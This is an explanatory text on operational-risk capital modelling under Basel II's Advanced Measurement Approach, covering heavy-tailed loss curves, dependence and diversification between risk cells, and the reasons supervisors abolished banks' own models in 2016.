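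The first large collections of loss data suggested that the lognormal curve might not be heavy-tailed enough. Moscadelli (2004), in *The modelling of operational risk*, analysed more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks had submitted to the Basel Committee in 2002, pooling them by business line. He used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics concerned with very large observations. According to this theory, losses above a high enough threshold follow the generalised Pareto distribution under fairly general conditions, whatever the smaller losses look like. That distribution fitted the largest losses well.

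The weight of that curve's tail depends on a parameter, ξ. When ξ is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare far out in the tail. Losses between €10 million and €100 million then add as much to the average as losses between €100 million and €1 billion, and each higher tenfold band adds the same amount again. These contributions add up without limit, so the distribution has no finite mean. The same is true whenever ξ is greater than 1. Moscadelli's estimates were above 1 for corporate finance, for trading and sales, and for payment and settlement.

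Simple calculations can produce an infinite mean. The 2024 review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* gives the example of picking a number at random between 0 and 1 and dividing 1 by it. Any finite set of results has an average, but the average does not settle on a fixed value as the set grows, because occasionally a result is large enough to outweigh most of the earlier ones. The review describes infinite-mean models as particularly useful for catastrophic and operational risks.

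The 99.9% value-at-risk still exists under such a model, but it can be enormous. Here is the effect of ξ in the simplest Pareto curve, for losses starting at €10,000.

| ξ | Median loss | Mean loss | Loss that one in 10,000 exceeds (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | €17,000 | €50,000 | €16 million |
| 1.0 | €20,000 | Infinite | €100 million |
| 1.2 | €23,000 | Infinite | €631 million |
| 1.4 | €26,000 | Infinite | €4.0 billion |

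The median loss rises by about half from the first row to the last, while the extreme loss becomes 250 times as large. The extreme loss grows by the same factor at each step, even as ξ passes 1. Beyond that point, however, the bank can no longer calculate an expected loss, so it cannot subtract one from its capital requirement, and the version of the single-loss approximation that adds the average annual total stops working. *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) drew attention to the problems these models create for the AMA, including their effect on the benefit a bank expects from having many different risks.

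Individual banks may not face losses like this. Horbenko and colleagues point to evidence that losses have finite means at individual banks, and that the mean may become infinite only when researchers pool many banks' data. Pooling can make a tail look heavier because it mixes banks of different sizes. Suppose σ is 2 at every bank, but the banks' values of μ vary around 12 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The pooled losses then have a σ of √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5. For an illustrative bank with ten losses a year and μ = 12, capital is €0.29 billion using its own curve and €1.81 billion using the pooled curve. Scaling each loss correctly before pooling would remove this error, but the correct scale isn't known.

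### Different curves fitted to the same losses

Dutta and Perry (2006), in *A Tale of Tails*, fitted models to each bank separately instead of pooling the banks' data. They used the 2004 US loss data, but only seven of the 23 banks had reported at least 1,000 losses. The median bank among the other 16 had reported fewer than 200. The data also contained more losses of $100,000 than of $90,000, probably because banks rounded or because lawsuits tend to settle at round sums. Many banks dated a suspicious number of losses to the last day of a month, quarter or year.

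Dutta and Perry fitted a range of severity curves to each of the seven banks' losses and simulated a million years with each curve. They could rule out thin-tailed curves such as the exponential, which failed statistical tests at nearly every bank. Several others, including the lognormal and the generalised Pareto, fitted most banks fairly well. But curves that fitted the same losses could give very different capital figures, sometimes more than 100% of the bank's assets. This is because capital depends on the shape of the curve beyond the recorded losses, and tests of fit mostly check the curve against losses that have already occurred.

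The extreme-value method that had worked well on Moscadelli's pooled data gave a reasonable capital figure for only two of the seven banks. The results were also very sensitive to the threshold where the curve began. Five of the seven banks had told regulators that they used some version of extreme value theory.

Dutta and Perry also tried drawing losses at random from each bank's own history instead of fitting a curve to them. The results were realistic and consistent across banks, but this method can never draw a loss larger than the largest on record. They warned that it would probably understate the capital needed by a bank whose data contained too few extreme losses.

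Dutta and Perry preferred the g-and-h distribution, which starts from a bell curve and stretches it, with one parameter for lopsidedness and another for the weight of the tails. It fitted the loss data from all seven banks and gave a median capital figure of 0.79% of assets, or 16.79% of gross income. They took this as evidence that operational losses follow a regular pattern and that a model can measure them.

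The consistency is encouraging, but the case for the curve rested partly on its estimates looking sensible. Dutta and Perry generally treated a capital figure as meaningful if it was below 3% of assets. They report that a limit of 10% would not have changed their conclusions, and acknowledge that some figures within the limit may have been unreasonably low. This test can rule out absurd estimates but cannot show that 0.79% is closer to the truth than 0.4% or 2%. The median of 16.79% of gross income is also close to the flat 15% that Basel II's simplest option required without any loss data.

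De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan also found that, in data from six large international banks, losses of the same event type looked quite similar from one bank to another. This makes it more plausible that one bank can learn from another's losses. The resulting estimates were also consistent with the amounts of capital that some large banks had disclosed, but this is weaker evidence because most banks had calculated their own figures with similar models.

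### Attempts to make the estimates more stable

By 2015, banks had several more years of data, but *Bank capital for operational risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) still described the models as fragile, with small changes in the data dramatically changing the results. The lognormal example shows how this happens. Suppose a bank estimates μ = 12 and σ = 2.5 from 50 losses, then suffers a loss of €1 billion. With 51 losses, its estimate of μ rises to 12.17 and its estimate of σ to about 2.76. Even if the bank still assumes ten losses a year, its capital figure roughly triples, from €1.81 billion to about €5.5 billion (illustrative).

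Some of this reaction is justified, since a billion-euro loss is evidence that such losses can happen. But the loss might also have been a freak event. Standard estimation methods don't limit how much a single loss can change the estimate. Horbenko and colleagues proposed robust estimators, which still count every loss but cap the influence of unusual ones.

Horbenko and colleagues tested these estimators on the 500 asset-management losses above $1.6 million in Algo OpData. The standard method, maximum likelihood, gave a ξ of 1.28. Two robust estimators gave 1.43 and 1.52, with capital figures 28% and 48% higher than under maximum likelihood. The robust estimators made the tail heavier, although robust methods are often assumed to shrink it by giving the largest losses less weight. All the estimates implied an infinite mean. That may partly reflect the data, which came from news reports and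 which they had not adjusted for inflation or the size of the bank.

The robust estimates would change much less if one extreme loss were added to the data. This stability is useful for a figure that a bank must recalculate regularly, but it does not show which estimate is most accurate, because nobody knows the true 99.9% value-at-risk. Horbenko and colleagues also concede that there is no sure way to tell whether an extreme loss is an outlier. If the loss is representative of the risks the bank faces, limiting its influence discards some of the bank's most useful evidence.

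A cruder approach is to delete the largest losses before fitting the curve. If the largest of the 50 losses in the illustrative example is €40 million, removing it cuts capital by about 40%, to €1.1 billion. Horbenko and colleagues warn that such estimators are generally biased and need correcting.

Truncation can also mean limiting how large a loss the model allows. This guarantees a finite mean and is realistic, since no bank can pay out an infinite amount. But suppose the bank in the example counts any loss above €10 billion as €10 billion. Capital is still about €1.8 billion when σ is 2.5 and €4.6 billion when σ is 2.75, because the losses that determine these figures are below the limit. With a limit of €1 billion, both figures fall to little more than €1 billion. The limit stabilises the capital figure only when it is low enough to determine that figure, and then someone has to justify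 the limit.

Better priors could help more, depending on their source. With 50 losses, an error of one standard error in σ multiplies a bank's capital by 2.5. If the bank could estimate σ from 1,000 losses at truly comparable banks, such an error would change its capital by about 23%, but comparable banks are hard to find. Scenarios contribute less. Shevchenko and Peters cite Cope's suggestion that, because the events are so rare, a scenario estimate should often count for fewer than ten observed losses, and possibly only one. As a rough guide, adding ten losses to the 50 would reduce the effect of one standard error from a factor of 2.5 to 2.3.

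Ames and colleagues proposed that regulators anchor the key parameters and let each bank use robust methods to scale its capital to its own data. If a regulator fixed σ at 2.5 for the cell in the example, the bank would mainly have to estimate μ, and an error of one standard error in μ would raise capital by about 42% or lower it by about 30%. That would be a large improvement, but fixing σ would also hide any real differences in σ between banks, and the regulator would have to choose the value from the same scarce data. If it chose 2.75 instead of 2.5, the requirement for every such cell would be two and a half times as high.

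## How the separate figures were added into one

A bank using the AMA usually produced several capital figures, one for each cell it modelled. Basel II's default was to add them up. The bank could use a lower total only if it estimated the dependence between its cells and satisfied its national supervisor that the estimates were sound and allowed for uncertainty, "particularly in periods of stress". A 2003 draft also required "a high degree of confidence" in the estimates, but the final text omitted that phrase.

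The Basel Committee gave examples of how dependence can arise. A recession can increase both fraud and rogue trading. A new senior manager can change the controls in several business lines at once. A flood can lead to looting, and then to fraudulent transactions.

Basel II offered no such option for combining operational risk with credit and market risk. A bank added its risk-weighted assets for all three, although these risks are linked too. *Operational risk dependencies*, an actuaries' working paper by Kelliher, Acharyya and colleagues, treats the links between operational risk and the other types as a subject in its own right.

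### The diversification benefit

Suppose a bank has two cells like the lognormal one in the earlier example, each with ten losses a year and capital of €1.81 billion (the figures are illustrative). Adding the two capital figures gives €3.63 billion. But if the cells are independent, the bank needs only €2.80 billion, the same as for one cell with 20 losses a year. The difference of about €0.8 billion, or 23% of the sum, is the diversification benefit. It arises because an extremely bad year in one cell will probably not be an extremely bad year in the other. For this bank, it would reduce risk-weighted assets by more than €10 billion.

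Banks had a strong reason to want low estimates of dependence accepted. Frachot, Roncalli and Salomon, writing from the risk department of the French bank Crédit Agricole, warned in *The Correlation Problem in Operational Risk* (2004) that adding the figures could sometimes require much more capital than the standardised approach, which would discourage banks from using the AMA. *Diversification effects in operational risk*, which uses loss data from the Italian bank UniCredit, offers a method a bank can use to show that it has treated diversification conservatively, so that it can reduce its capital. This motive is a reason to check the assumptions behind the estimates, though it doesn't make the estimates wrong.

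Frachot and colleagues argued that addition was far too cautious. They calculated that if two cells are independent, the sum of their capital figures corresponds to a loss expected once in a million years instead of once in 1,000. But one in a million is the chance that both cells exceed their own figures in the same year. The bank's total can also exceed the sum because of a single enormous loss in one cell. For the two lognormal cells, the chance of a total above €3.63 billion is about one in 1,600 a year, so addition is only slightly cautious here.

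A bank could also get the benefit without asking for it, by merging the two cells before modelling them. It would then calculate €2.80 billion directly, because the loss distribution approach already treats losses within a cell as independent. The Basel Committee noticed this and expected banks with few cells to justify their choice. Of the 42 AMA banks in its 2008 survey, 19 used 20 cells or fewer, including one that used a single cell for the whole bank, and four used more than 1,000.

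### Correlated frequencies

The simplest way to model dependence is to link the number of losses in different cells. The bank might assume, for example, that internal and external frauds both become more common in a recession. In its simulation, it draws the number of internal frauds and the number of external frauds jointly, but still draws the size of each loss separately.

Frachot and colleagues worked out how much this links the cells' annual totals. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0% for no straight-line relationship to 100% for perfect step. (It can also be negative, when one tends to rise as the other falls.) If N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of losses, Z₁ and Z₂ the annual totals, and severity is lognormal, then

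cor(Z₁, Z₂) = cor(N₁, N₂) × exp(−σ₁²/2 − σ₂²/2)

With σ at 2.5 in both cells, even a perfect correlation between the numbers of losses produces a correlation of only 0.2% between the totals. When both cells have many losses in a year, both totals tend to be somewhat higher, but the size of the largest loss matters much more, and the model draws that independently for each cell. The capital figure also hardly changes. If both cells have the same number of losses every year, the single-loss approximation still gives €2.80 billion, because the bank still averages 20 losses a year, any of which could be enormous.

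Using loss data from the bank Crédit Lyonnais, Frachot and colleagues put the maximum correlation between two cells' totals below 4%. They attribute this to σ being above 1.5 in every cell. By their formula, though, two cells with σ of 1.5 could reach 10.5%, and a maximum below 4% requires a σ of about 1.8 in both. The correlation is low either way, mostly because they assume that the sizes of losses in different cells are independent.

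They defended the assumption that the sizes of different types of loss are independent by arguing that the standard model requires it. If the size of external frauds depended on the size of internal frauds, the sizes of two external frauds in the same year would generally depend on each other too, which the model does not allow. They also tried a version in which years with more losses had larger ones, and found that the correlation was probably still no higher than 10%. However, being consistent with the standard model does not make the assumption accurate in a recession.

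They proposed that banks combine their cells with a formula that uses a fixed correlation of no more than 5–10%. The formula subtracts each cell's expected loss from its capital, combines the results with a square-root rule, and adds the expected losses back. For the two lognormal cells, it gives €2.65 billion at 5% and €2.71 billion at 10%, both below the €2.80 billion needed when the cells are independent. The square-root rule is exact when losses follow a bell curve, but it understates the capital two heavy-tailed cells need together.

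### Common shocks

A common-shock model gives each of two cells some losses of its own and uses a separate random process to produce events that hit both. It is an alternative to recording everything with a common cause as one loss. Brechmann, Czado and Paterlini, in *Modeling dependence of operational loss frequencies*, address the closely related problem of losses that happen together but belong to different business lines or event types.

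Suppose that two of the ten annual losses in each cell come from shared events. The correlation between the numbers of losses is then 20%. If the model still draws the size of the loss separately in each cell, the shared events barely affect capital, as with any other correlated frequencies. If a severe shared event causes a large loss in both cells, capital rises. The table shows the extreme case, in which a shared event causes exactly the same loss in both cells.

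| Assumption about the two cells | Capital, € billion (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Completely independent | 2.80 |
| Same number of losses every year, independent sizes | 2.80 |
| 2 in 10 losses shared, with equal sizes | 2.97 |
| 5 in 10 losses shared, with equal sizes | 3.22 |
| All losses shared, with equal sizes | 3.63 |

In the last row, the cells' totals are identical every year, so the combined figure equals the sum of the separate ones. The figure depends most on whether the cells have large losses in the same years. The shared events are also easier to discuss with a supervisor than a correlation is, because the supervisor can ask which floods or lawsuits the bank has in mind. The bank still has to estimate how often these events occur and how much they cost each cell, usually from very few examples.

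### Copulas

A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. It lets a bank leave the distribution of each cell's annual total as it is and choose the dependence separately. With a Gaussian copula, the commonest kind, the computer simulates a year in these steps:

1. It draws one number for each cell from a bell curve, with a chosen correlation between the numbers.
2. It converts each number to a percentile. A draw of 3.09, for example, becomes the 99.9th percentile.
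3. It looks up the annual loss at that percentile in each cell's own distribution.
4. It adds the losses to get the bank's total for the year.

After many simulated years, the bank reads off the 99.9% value-at-risk of the total.

Under a Gaussian copula, the link between cells fades as losses become more extreme, a property called having no tail dependence. A t-copula avoids this by dividing both bell-curve draws by the same random quantity, which is occasionally very small and makes both results extreme at once. For example, suppose two cells have a correlation of 30% and one of them has a one-in-1,000 year. The chance that the other has one too would be 0.1% if the cells were independent, but it is about 1.5% under a Gaussian copula and about 17% under a t-copula with four degrees of freedom, a setting with strong tail dependence. A bank could therefore report a 30% correlation with either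 copula while assuming very different things about the years that determine capital.

In the 2008 survey, 36% of AMA banks used a Gaussian copula and 10% used a t-copula. Another 29% did not model dependence. The Basel Committee warned that the Gaussian copula might understate the chance of joint extreme events. Banks most often based their dependence estimates on expert judgement (40%), followed by internal losses (36%).

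### When addition is not cautious

Adding the figures does not always give the highest result, although it has so far. Suppose two independent cells each have a 0.08% chance a year of losing €1 billion, and otherwise lose nothing (the figures are illustrative).

| | Chance of losing at least €1 billion | 99.9% value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|
| First cell | 0.08% | €0 |
| Second cell | 0.08% | €0 |
| Both cells, independent | 0.16% | €1 billion |
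| Both cells, if their losses always coincide | 0.08% | €0 |

Each cell's value-at-risk is zero because its chance of a loss is below 0.1%, so the sum is also zero. But the chance that at least one cell has a loss is about 0.16%, which is above 0.1%, so the bank's value-at-risk is €1 billion. With 56 such cells, the bank would have a 4.4% chance of losing at least €1 billion in a year, and the separate figures would still add up to zero.

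Perfect dependence gives the lowest figure in this example because both losses occur in the same 0.08% of years, and value-at-risk doesn't measure how bad those years are. If the losses are independent, about twice as many years have a loss.

A bank with a 0.16% chance of a €1 billion loss could split the risk into two cells and reduce its requirement from €1 billion to nothing. This is the opposite of what Frachot and colleagues had complained about, which was that under addition a bank with more cells would need more capital.

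One remedy would be to measure the average loss in the worst 0.1% of years. This average is €0.8 billion for each cell and about €1 billion for the two combined, so the sum of the separate figures, €1.6 billion, is more than enough. The average for the whole bank can never exceed the sum of the averages for its parts, but it is infinite if the loss distribution has no finite mean.

The same effect can occur with ordinary loss curves if their tails are heavy enough. For Pareto losses, a higher ξ means a heavier tail. Two independent, identical cells are about twice as likely as one to have a loss above some very high amount. To bring the chance back to 0.1%, the bank has to multiply that amount by 2^ξ. Adding the two cells' figures only doubles it, which is too little when ξ is above 1.

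| ξ | Capital for two independent cells, as a multiple of one | Compared with simple addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.74 | 13% lower |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | About the same |
| 1.2 | 2.30 | 15% higher |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 32% higher |

The diversification benefit disappears at ξ = 1, where the mean loss becomes infinite, and above that diversification increases the capital requirement. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin pointed out this problem for the AMA in 2006. Moscadelli's estimates of ξ were above 1 for six of the eight business lines, though pooling different banks' losses may have inflated them. So the same uncertainty about the tail that made a single cell's capital hard to estimate also made it unclear whether adding two cells' capital figures overstated or understated the capital needed.

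Even when the mean is finite, addition doesn't give the highest possible figure. Shevchenko and Peters cite two papers by the mathematician Paul Embrechts and co-authors for this point, and say that it often applies to heavy-tailed losses at high percentiles. The two lognormal cells can show this if their worst 0.1% of years coincide but in reverse order, so that the first cell's most extreme year falls in the mildest of the second cell's bad years. The smallest total in this group then comes when both cells are in the middle of their bad years, with losses of €2.76 billion each. This makes the bank's value-at-risk €5.53 billion, against €3.63 billion from addition. It is hard to think of a real cause for such a neat pattern, but it shows that "perfect dependence" is not the worst case for value-at-risk.

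### What loss data show about dependence

Early evidence suggested that dependence between losses was weak. In *Observed correlations and dependencies among operational losses in the ORX consortium database*, Cope and Antonini directly examined losses from the many banks that pool their data through ORX, which the calculation by Frachot and colleagues had not done. They found little evidence of strong correlations between business lines, event types or cells, and slight evidence of tail dependence in quarterly totals.

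Abdymomunov and Ergen (2016) reached a different conclusion in *Correlations and Systemic Risk in Operational Losses of the U.S. Banking Industry*, using data that US banks had reported to their supervisors. For tail losses, they found that the median correlation between the main types of operational risk within a bank was around 30%, and at some banks it was above 50%. Earlier studies had typically found 5–10%. They calculated that ignoring the higher correlations would significantly understate the risk.

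These findings could both be right if most losses are nearly unrelated but the largest ones tend to occur together. Recessions may be one reason they do. Abdymomunov, Curti and Mihov (2020), in *U.S. Banking Sector Operational Losses and the Macroeconomic Environment*, found that large US banks lose more in bad economic conditions, largely because extreme losses become both more frequent and more severe. Losses from failures to meet obligations to clients and from badly designed products were particularly sensitive to economic conditions. If a recession makes losses larger in several cells, their sizes are not independent, and the main reason for expecting a low correlation no longer holds.

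Dependence between banks matters to supervisors too. Berger, Curti and colleagues (2020), in *Operational Risk is More Systemic than You Think*, studied 290,872 losses of at least $20,000 at 26 large US bank groups between 2002 and 2016. They compared each group's quarterly losses with its contribution to systemic risk, the danger that the financial system as a whole gets into trouble. They estimated that contribution mainly from share prices and balance sheets. A loss in the top 1%, relative to the bank's assets, was associated with a rise of about two standard deviations in the bank's contribution to systemic risk. In the average quarter, such losses made up about 85% of the money lost. The link between losses and systemic risk was stronger for banks that were already close to distress.

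Abdymomunov and Ergen estimated an average correlation of 42% between large banks' operational losses. If several banks have all claimed too large a diversification benefit, they could therefore run short of capital together. In a 2021 revision, Berger and colleagues identified losses that hit several institutions at the same time as one of the ways operational risk threatens financial stability. The 42% estimate doesn't measure the correlation between cells inside one bank, so it doesn't show how large a diversification benefit a bank should get.

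### Too few joint extremes

A bank with ten years of records has 40 quarterly totals for each cell. Even if those totals followed bell curves, a correlation estimated from them would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. An estimate of 20% would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly zero to 50%, which includes the values argued for by both sides of the dispute. Heavy-tailed losses make the estimate even less reliable, because one quarter with two large losses can determine most of it.

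Ordinary correlation also doesn't fully describe what happens in extreme years, which is what the bank's capital depends on. The data contain hardly any years in which two cells were extreme together. Here is how often both cells would have a one-in-1,000 year at the same time under the copulas above.

| Dependence | Expected wait for a joint extreme (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000,000 years |
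| Gaussian copula, 30% correlation | About 67,000 years |
| t-copula, 30% correlation | About 6,000 years |

A decade without a joint extreme is almost equally likely in all three cases. Looking at milder events helps only a little, because the expected number of years in which both cells have a one-in-ten-year total is 0.1 per decade if they are independent and about 0.2 under the Gaussian copula. A bank with all 56 cells would also have to estimate the dependence for 1,540 pairs.

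Pooling data from many banks would provide more observations, but those from banks hit by the same recession would not be independent. Also, if one scandal leads to a fraud loss this year and a legal settlement four years later, a comparison of annual totals will not show that the two losses are related.

*Modelling Extremal Dependence for Operational Risk by a Bipartite Graph* (2019) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It represents the dependence between heavy-tailed losses as a network and, using data from the Italian banking system, reports reliable estimates from few observations. Assuming a simple structure can make scarce data more informative, as assuming a lognormal curve does for a single cell. But the estimates then depend on the assumption that the same structure holds for losses larger than any on record.

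### The benefits that banks claimed

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) compared AMA banks' actual capital with the sum of their separate figures. At the median bank, actual capital was 22.4% lower. For a hypothetical bank whose separate figures added up to €2 billion, that difference would cut capital by €448 million and risk-weighted assets by €5.6 billion.

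The reduction varied widely between banks. At a quarter of them, capital was 52% of the sum of the separate figures or less, and at least another quarter had no reduction. The Japanese banks took none. The median reduction was 39% in Europe and 43% in North America, the only two regions where banks reported adjusting for correlation.

The Committee also compared the banks' capital with what they would have needed if all their cells were independent. The median bank's capital was only 8.3% higher. The two medians may come from different banks, but for a bank that matched both, capital under independence would be about 72% of the sum. Its allowance for dependence would have raised capital only about a fifth of the way from that level to the full sum.

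That was close to the low correlations that Frachot and colleagues had recommended. The banks' figures were for 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis and years before studies of US supervisory data found stronger links between extreme losses. In its 2009 survey report, the Basel Committee asked banks to include a "suitable margin of conservatism" for dependence but did not say how large it should be.

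## Why supervisors withdrew banks' own models

The Basel Committee let each bank decide the size of that margin, as it did with most choices in an AMA model. Operational-risk modelling was an emerging field when the Committee was designing the rules in 2001, and prescribing one method would have meant deciding which was best, according to *Adios AMA* in the trade publication Risk.net. The Committee expected banks' methods to become more alike as the field matured.

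In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abolishing the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), which let banks calculate operational-risk capital with their own models. The Basel Committee (2016) called this modelling "unduly complex" and said the AMA had produced excessive variation in risk-weighted assets and too little capital at some banks. According to its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), the lack of comparability between banks had also eroded confidence in capital ratios.

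The Committee publicly complained that the models were too complex, that nobody could compare their results, and that some of those results were too low. Two other explanations are plausible but rest more on inference. One is that nobody could properly test the models against actual losses, and the other is that the models took too much work to supervise.

### How much the models differed

The Committee first surveyed banks' methods in 2006. Risk.net's report on the results, *AMA diversity surprises experts*, described a near total lack of consensus. In 2008 the Committee ran a larger exercise with 121 banks from 17 countries, 119 of which supplied data on 10.6 million losses totalling €59.6 billion. The 42 AMA banks also answered a questionnaire on their methods. Twenty were in Europe (including South Africa), ten in North America, seven in Japan and five in Australia. Some were still waiting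 for their supervisors' approval.

Here are some of the answers that the Basel Committee published in 2009. Banks could choose more than one answer to some questions.

| Modelling choice | Answers from the 42 AMA banks |
|---|---|
| Number of cells | From one (one bank) to more than 3,000 (two banks) |
| Distribution for frequency | Poisson 93%, negative binomial 19% |
| Structure of the severity model | One curve for all losses 31%, one model with separate curves for ordinary and extreme losses 29%, separate models for small and large losses 19%, other 21% |
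| Separate curve for extreme losses | Generalised Pareto 31%, lognormal 14%, various others |
| Share of capital that came from scenarios | Median 55%, middle half of banks 33–84% |

The banks largely agreed on how to model the frequency of losses, which has a modest effect on capital, but disagreed on how to model their severity, which has a very large effect. Only one bank used the g-and-h curve that Dutta and Perry had recommended.

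Among the 31 banks that fed scenarios directly into their calculations, scenarios supplied 84% of capital at the median Japanese bank and 33% at the median North American one. This difference may be partly justified, because Japanese banks had recorded far fewer losses for their size and so had less other data to use. Four banks based their models on scenarios alone.

The range in the number of cells is harder to justify. The Committee thought modellers' preferences might explain the range as much as real differences in risk did. It also acknowledged that banks with similar risks could end up with different amounts of capital.

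Capital varied widely among AMA banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision found that the median AMA bank held operational-risk capital equal to 10.83% of gross income, and that the middle half ranged from 8.38% to 13.83%. A bank with gross income of €10 billion, for example, would hold €838 million at the low end of that range and €1,383 million, or 65% more, at the high end. At banks that did not use the AMA, the middle half ranged from 11.33% to 15.03%, so the high end was 33% above the low end. Part of this smaller spread arose because the Committee divided capital by one year's income, while the simple methods used a three-year average.

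The Committee expected some variation because banks with different risks should have different requirements, so this variation doesn't prove that the models were wrong. A better test is to apply several models to the same bank's losses. Dutta and Perry had done this and found that curves that fitted about equally well gave very different results. Together with the survey, their finding is strong evidence that banks' results were not comparable, but it doesn't show how much of the 65% gap came from the models and how much from the banks' actual risks.

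### Testing a one-in-1,000-year figure

In its 2009 survey report, the Basel Committee asked AMA banks to measure "in some fashion" how well their models had performed against actual losses. Supervisors could hardly test the capital figure itself this way, because a bank's annual losses should exceed it only about once in 1,000 years. The table shows the probability that no bank's annual losses exceed its figure in a decade, both if the figure is right and if it is too low, assuming that losses are independent across years and banks.

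| True chance of exceeding the figure in a year | One bank, no breach in 10 years | 42 banks, no breach in 10 years (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the figure is right) | 99% | 66% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 12% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.5% |

A supervisor who watches one bank for a decade learns almost nothing about whether its model is accurate, even if the bank's losses are ten times as likely to exceed its capital figure as it claims. Watching all 42 banks could show that the models were badly wrong on average, but not which models were wrong. In practice it would show less, because several banks' losses might exceed their figures in the same recession.

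In the 2008 loss data, the median AMA bank's largest recorded loss was about 4% of its operational-risk capital. That ratio is compatible with either a correct capital figure or one that was 60% too low. In the lognormal cell from the earlier example, the largest of 50 losses would typically be about 2% of the correct figure and about 6% of the low one (both illustrative).

Banks could test less extreme predictions, such as the number of losses in a year or the total that annual losses should exceed one year in ten. These tests could identify some models that needed fixing, but a model could pass them and still be badly wrong about extreme losses. The arithmetic is a strong argument against relying on the models, but the Committee's 2016 announcement did not mention testing, so we can only infer that this argument influenced the decision.

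### Legal settlements after the crisis

Most of the loss data in the 2008 exercise ended in December 2007 or March 2008, so they contained almost nothing from the financial crisis. The 20 largest of the 10.6 million losses accounted for €17.6 billion, or 29.5% of the total. The category with the highest losses was clients, products and business practices, which includes mis-selling claims. Much of its total came from very large losses at a few banks.

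Settlements of lawsuits from the crisis then added large losses in this same category, many of them in 2012 and 2013. For an AMA bank, a settlement used up capital and could also raise the capital requirement. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 10%. It pays €1 billion to settle a lawsuit, which reduces the ratio to 9%. Its model then estimates a higher risk because of the payment, which raises the operational-risk requirement by €500 million. This adds €6.25 billion to risk-weighted assets, and the ratio falls to 8.5%.

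The increase makes sense if the bank is likely to face similar lawsuits, but less sense if it has already closed the business that caused the trouble. In the 2006 survey, some banks kept losses from abandoned businesses in their databases for future reference, while others excluded them once they were sure no new losses could follow.

Raiffeisen Bank International, an Austrian bank, gave up its own model because of this sensitivity. Risk.net reported in *RBI reverts to standardised op risk modelling to smooth out charges* that the bank wanted its capital requirement to react less to sudden provisions for legal claims, such as those from foreign-currency mortgage borrowers in Poland. Its regulators approved the change. These claims were separate from the main wave of settlements after the crisis, but they affected the model in the same way.

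The simple methods, by contrast, ignored a bank's losses, so their requirements had not risen after the crisis. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2014), summarising the Committee's October 2014 consultation, noted that AMA figures were often benchmarked against the simple methods, whose requirements the Committee considered too low on average. A modelled figure could therefore look reasonable only because the benchmark was also too low.

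### Choices that lowered capital

At the median AMA bank, the ratio of operational-risk capital to gross income was 15% lower than the 12.79% at the median bank using other methods. The gap appeared in all four regions that had AMA banks. AMA banks also had less capital per large loss. The table, calculated from the Committee's medians, shows how far AMA banks were below the others on each measure.

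| Region | Capital relative to gross income | Capital relative to the yearly number of losses of €100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 44% lower | 31% lower |
| Europe | 12% lower | 37% lower |
| Japan | 15% lower | 59% lower |
| North America | 11% lower | 27% lower |
| All regions | 15% lower | 42% lower |

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision advised some caution in comparing AMA banks with other banks. AMA banks were generally larger and had better systems for collecting loss data, so the other banks may have suffered large losses that they failed to record. The comparison also depends on the measure of size. In North America, AMA banks had more capital relative to total assets than other banks did.

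The survey identified several choices that reduced capital, including using few cells and low estimates of dependence. Some banks also capped the size of the losses or scenarios they entered in their models. The Basel Committee said that such caps significantly affected capital and that banks should document why the caps were acceptable.

None of this proves that banks made these choices to reduce capital. Merging cells gives a bank more loss data for fitting each curve, and a cap can prevent an absurd result. But a bank with several defensible models had a financial reason to choose one that produced a low capital figure, and its supervisor would have struggled to show that the choice was wrong.

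The AMA average could also be low even if no individual model was biased. Banks in the United States could not use the simple methods. Elsewhere, a bank whose model gave a higher figure than those methods had little reason to apply for approval. Banks whose models gave lower figures would be more likely to apply, and some of those figures would be lower only because of errors in estimating the tail.

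The evidence therefore supports the claim that the AMA rewarded choices that lowered capital. How often banks made those choices in order to lower capital can only be inferred. The Basel Committee said in 2016 that some banks had too little capital, but it did not name them. It expected the new formula to leave capital requirements roughly unchanged for most banks and raise them for some, which suggests that it did not think every model was too lenient.

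### The work of supervising the models

In December 2010 the Basel Committee wrote that the AMA's flexibility required "substantial efforts by national authorities" to ensure that it was applied consistently. To assess a model, a supervisor had to examine its loss data, scenarios, choice of cells, severity curves and assumptions about dependence. A choice that was reasonable by itself could be unreasonable when combined with others. For example, a low correlation matters much more in a model with hundreds of cells than in one with two.

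Supervisors could leave only some of the checking to auditors. Internal or external auditors reviewed the internal loss data at 93% of the surveyed banks and the scenarios at 83%, but the external loss data at only 45%. The Basel Committee also questioned whether banks' audit staff always had the expertise to challenge operational-risk specialists. The Committee was unsure how a bank with a very large number of cells could make its calculation transparent enough for anyone to understand where its diversification came from.

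Supervising the models was clearly demanding, but the Committee did not mention the burden on supervisors when it complained about complexity in 2016. It is reasonable to infer that the workload contributed to the decision to withdraw them, but there is no evidence of how much.

### Standardise the models or abolish them

The Basel Committee first tried to make banks' models more alike. In June 2011 it issued guidelines on data, modelling and governance, and it still expected practice to converge on a "narrower band" of effective methods. Its October 2014 consultation proposed replacing only the methods that did not use models. A month later, according to Risk.net's *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*, the Committee suggested that the AMA might need simplifying.

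Regulators discussed lowering the confidence level from 99.9% to 99%. This would have made the models easier to test, since a bank's annual losses should exceed a 99% figure once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000. It would have done less to make the capital figure stable. In the lognormal cell, raising σ from 2.5 to 2.75 increases the 99% figure from about €0.41 billion to about €0.87 billion (illustrative), so an error that multiplied capital by 2.5 at 99.9% would still have roughly doubled it at 99%.

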